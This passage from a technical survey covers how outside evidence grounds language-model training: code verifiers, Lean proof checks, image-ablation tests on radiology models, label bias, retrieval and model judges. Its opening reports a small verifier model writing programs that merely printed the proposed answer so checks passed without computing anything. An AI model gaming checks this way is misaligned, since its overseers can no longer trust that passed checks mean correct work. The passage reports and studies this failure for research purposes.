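Outside evidence that is too unreliable can lower accuracy. In the experiments with code checks, a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters often wrote a program that simply printed the proposed answer, so the check passed without calculating anything. Training with this verifier gave 32.0% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 34.6% for training with plain majority votes.

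Proof checkers are much stricter. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses votes to propose an answer and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to determine whether to accept it. One model translates the problem and proposed answer into Lean's language up to eight times, a second selects a translation that seems faithful, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove it.

Translation is the weak point, because Lean can correctly verify a proof of a mistranslated statement. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) found that 0.7–1.2% of the answers Lean accepted on 630 maths problems were wrong. Choosing proved answers first, and using a majority vote when there was no proof, raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.9% to as much as 59.8%. A stronger model that started at 94.1% gained at most 0.6 points. These gains came from selecting answers, without further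 training.

Even correct gold labels can fail to tie a model's answers to the evidence if the model can match most of the labels without using it. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, used a version of PadChest in which 81% of the correct answers were "yes", so a model could score 81% without looking at an X-ray. LLaVA-Rad, a model built for radiology, scored 82.6% and changed its answer on only 1.5% of questions when they were reworded. But 99.3% of its answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the image.

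They also compared models before and after training for consistency across paraphrases. These percentages are calculated from their counts. The MedGemma rows show the version in which they adapted every layer.

| Model and test set | Answer changes with the wording | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, MIMIC-CXR | 42.9% → 4.1% | 55% → 81% |
| MedGemma, PadChest | 81.7% → 23.8% | 43% → 79% |
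| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | 30.8% → 21.8% | 79% → 68% |
| LLaVA-Rad, PadChest | 1.5% → 25.4% | 99% → 65% |

MedGemma became more consistent but apparently relied less on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan call this a paradox in which greater consistency reduces safety. On MIMIC-CXR, however, LLaVA-Rad became more consistent and also relied more on the image.

An unchanged answer does not prove that a model ignored the image. A model that read every X-ray perfectly but always said "yes" without an image would give the same answer both times on half of a balanced set. Still, removing the image is an easy way to find models that may be ignoring it, a problem that accuracy and consistency scores can both miss.

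### Contested and uncheckable questions

Labels are least reliable on questions where the labellers share the model's misconception. Suppose people label 20 statements and give the popular but wrong answer on two of them. A probe that has learned popular belief will match all 20 labels, while one that has learned the truth will match only 18. Collecting more labels from the same people would make the first probe look even more clearly like the right choice.

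Experts should do better on technical questions, but their time is expensive. *DecomposeRL* (2026) therefore trains models to check claims using labels for whatever share of the claims developers choose, and majority verdicts for the rest. The paper argues that these verdicts are usually correct when the accompanying document settles the claim. Such documents do not settle the contested claims for which expert labels would be most valuable.

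Retrieval, which supplies a model with documents, seems best suited to obscure facts. A reference work may record a little-known politician's birthplace correctly even if the model gives a wrong one with high confidence. Retrieval is less dependable against popular myths, because many pages may repeat them. Xu and colleagues' experiments also showed that misleading text in a prompt can easily overturn correct answers, so retrieving a misleading document could make a model's answers worse.

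Experiments and observed outcomes depend much less on what people believe. Election results show which forecasts were closer, and a laboratory test can contradict every textbook. But such evidence can be slow and expensive to obtain, and for many historical or medical questions no decisive experiment is possible.

Some methods use another model to evaluate answers when no outside check exists. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) replaces the usual check against a correct answer with a signal from a second model. This can correct errors that only the first model makes, but different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses a small set of labels to estimate how reliable a model judge's scores are, and rewards answers according to a range instead of a single score. The estimate may be misleading if the labelled questions are easier than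 the rest.

Questions of value may have no correct answer to use as a label. Pres and colleagues suggest requiring a model to give similar answers only to users who share a stated set of values. This would be reasonable for advice about how to vote. If developers applied it to factual questions, the model could consistently repeat each group's myths.

Combining sources of outside evidence helps most when their errors have different causes, since a source that copied another adds no evidence. If two sources each answer yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy and err independently, an answer they agree on has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong.
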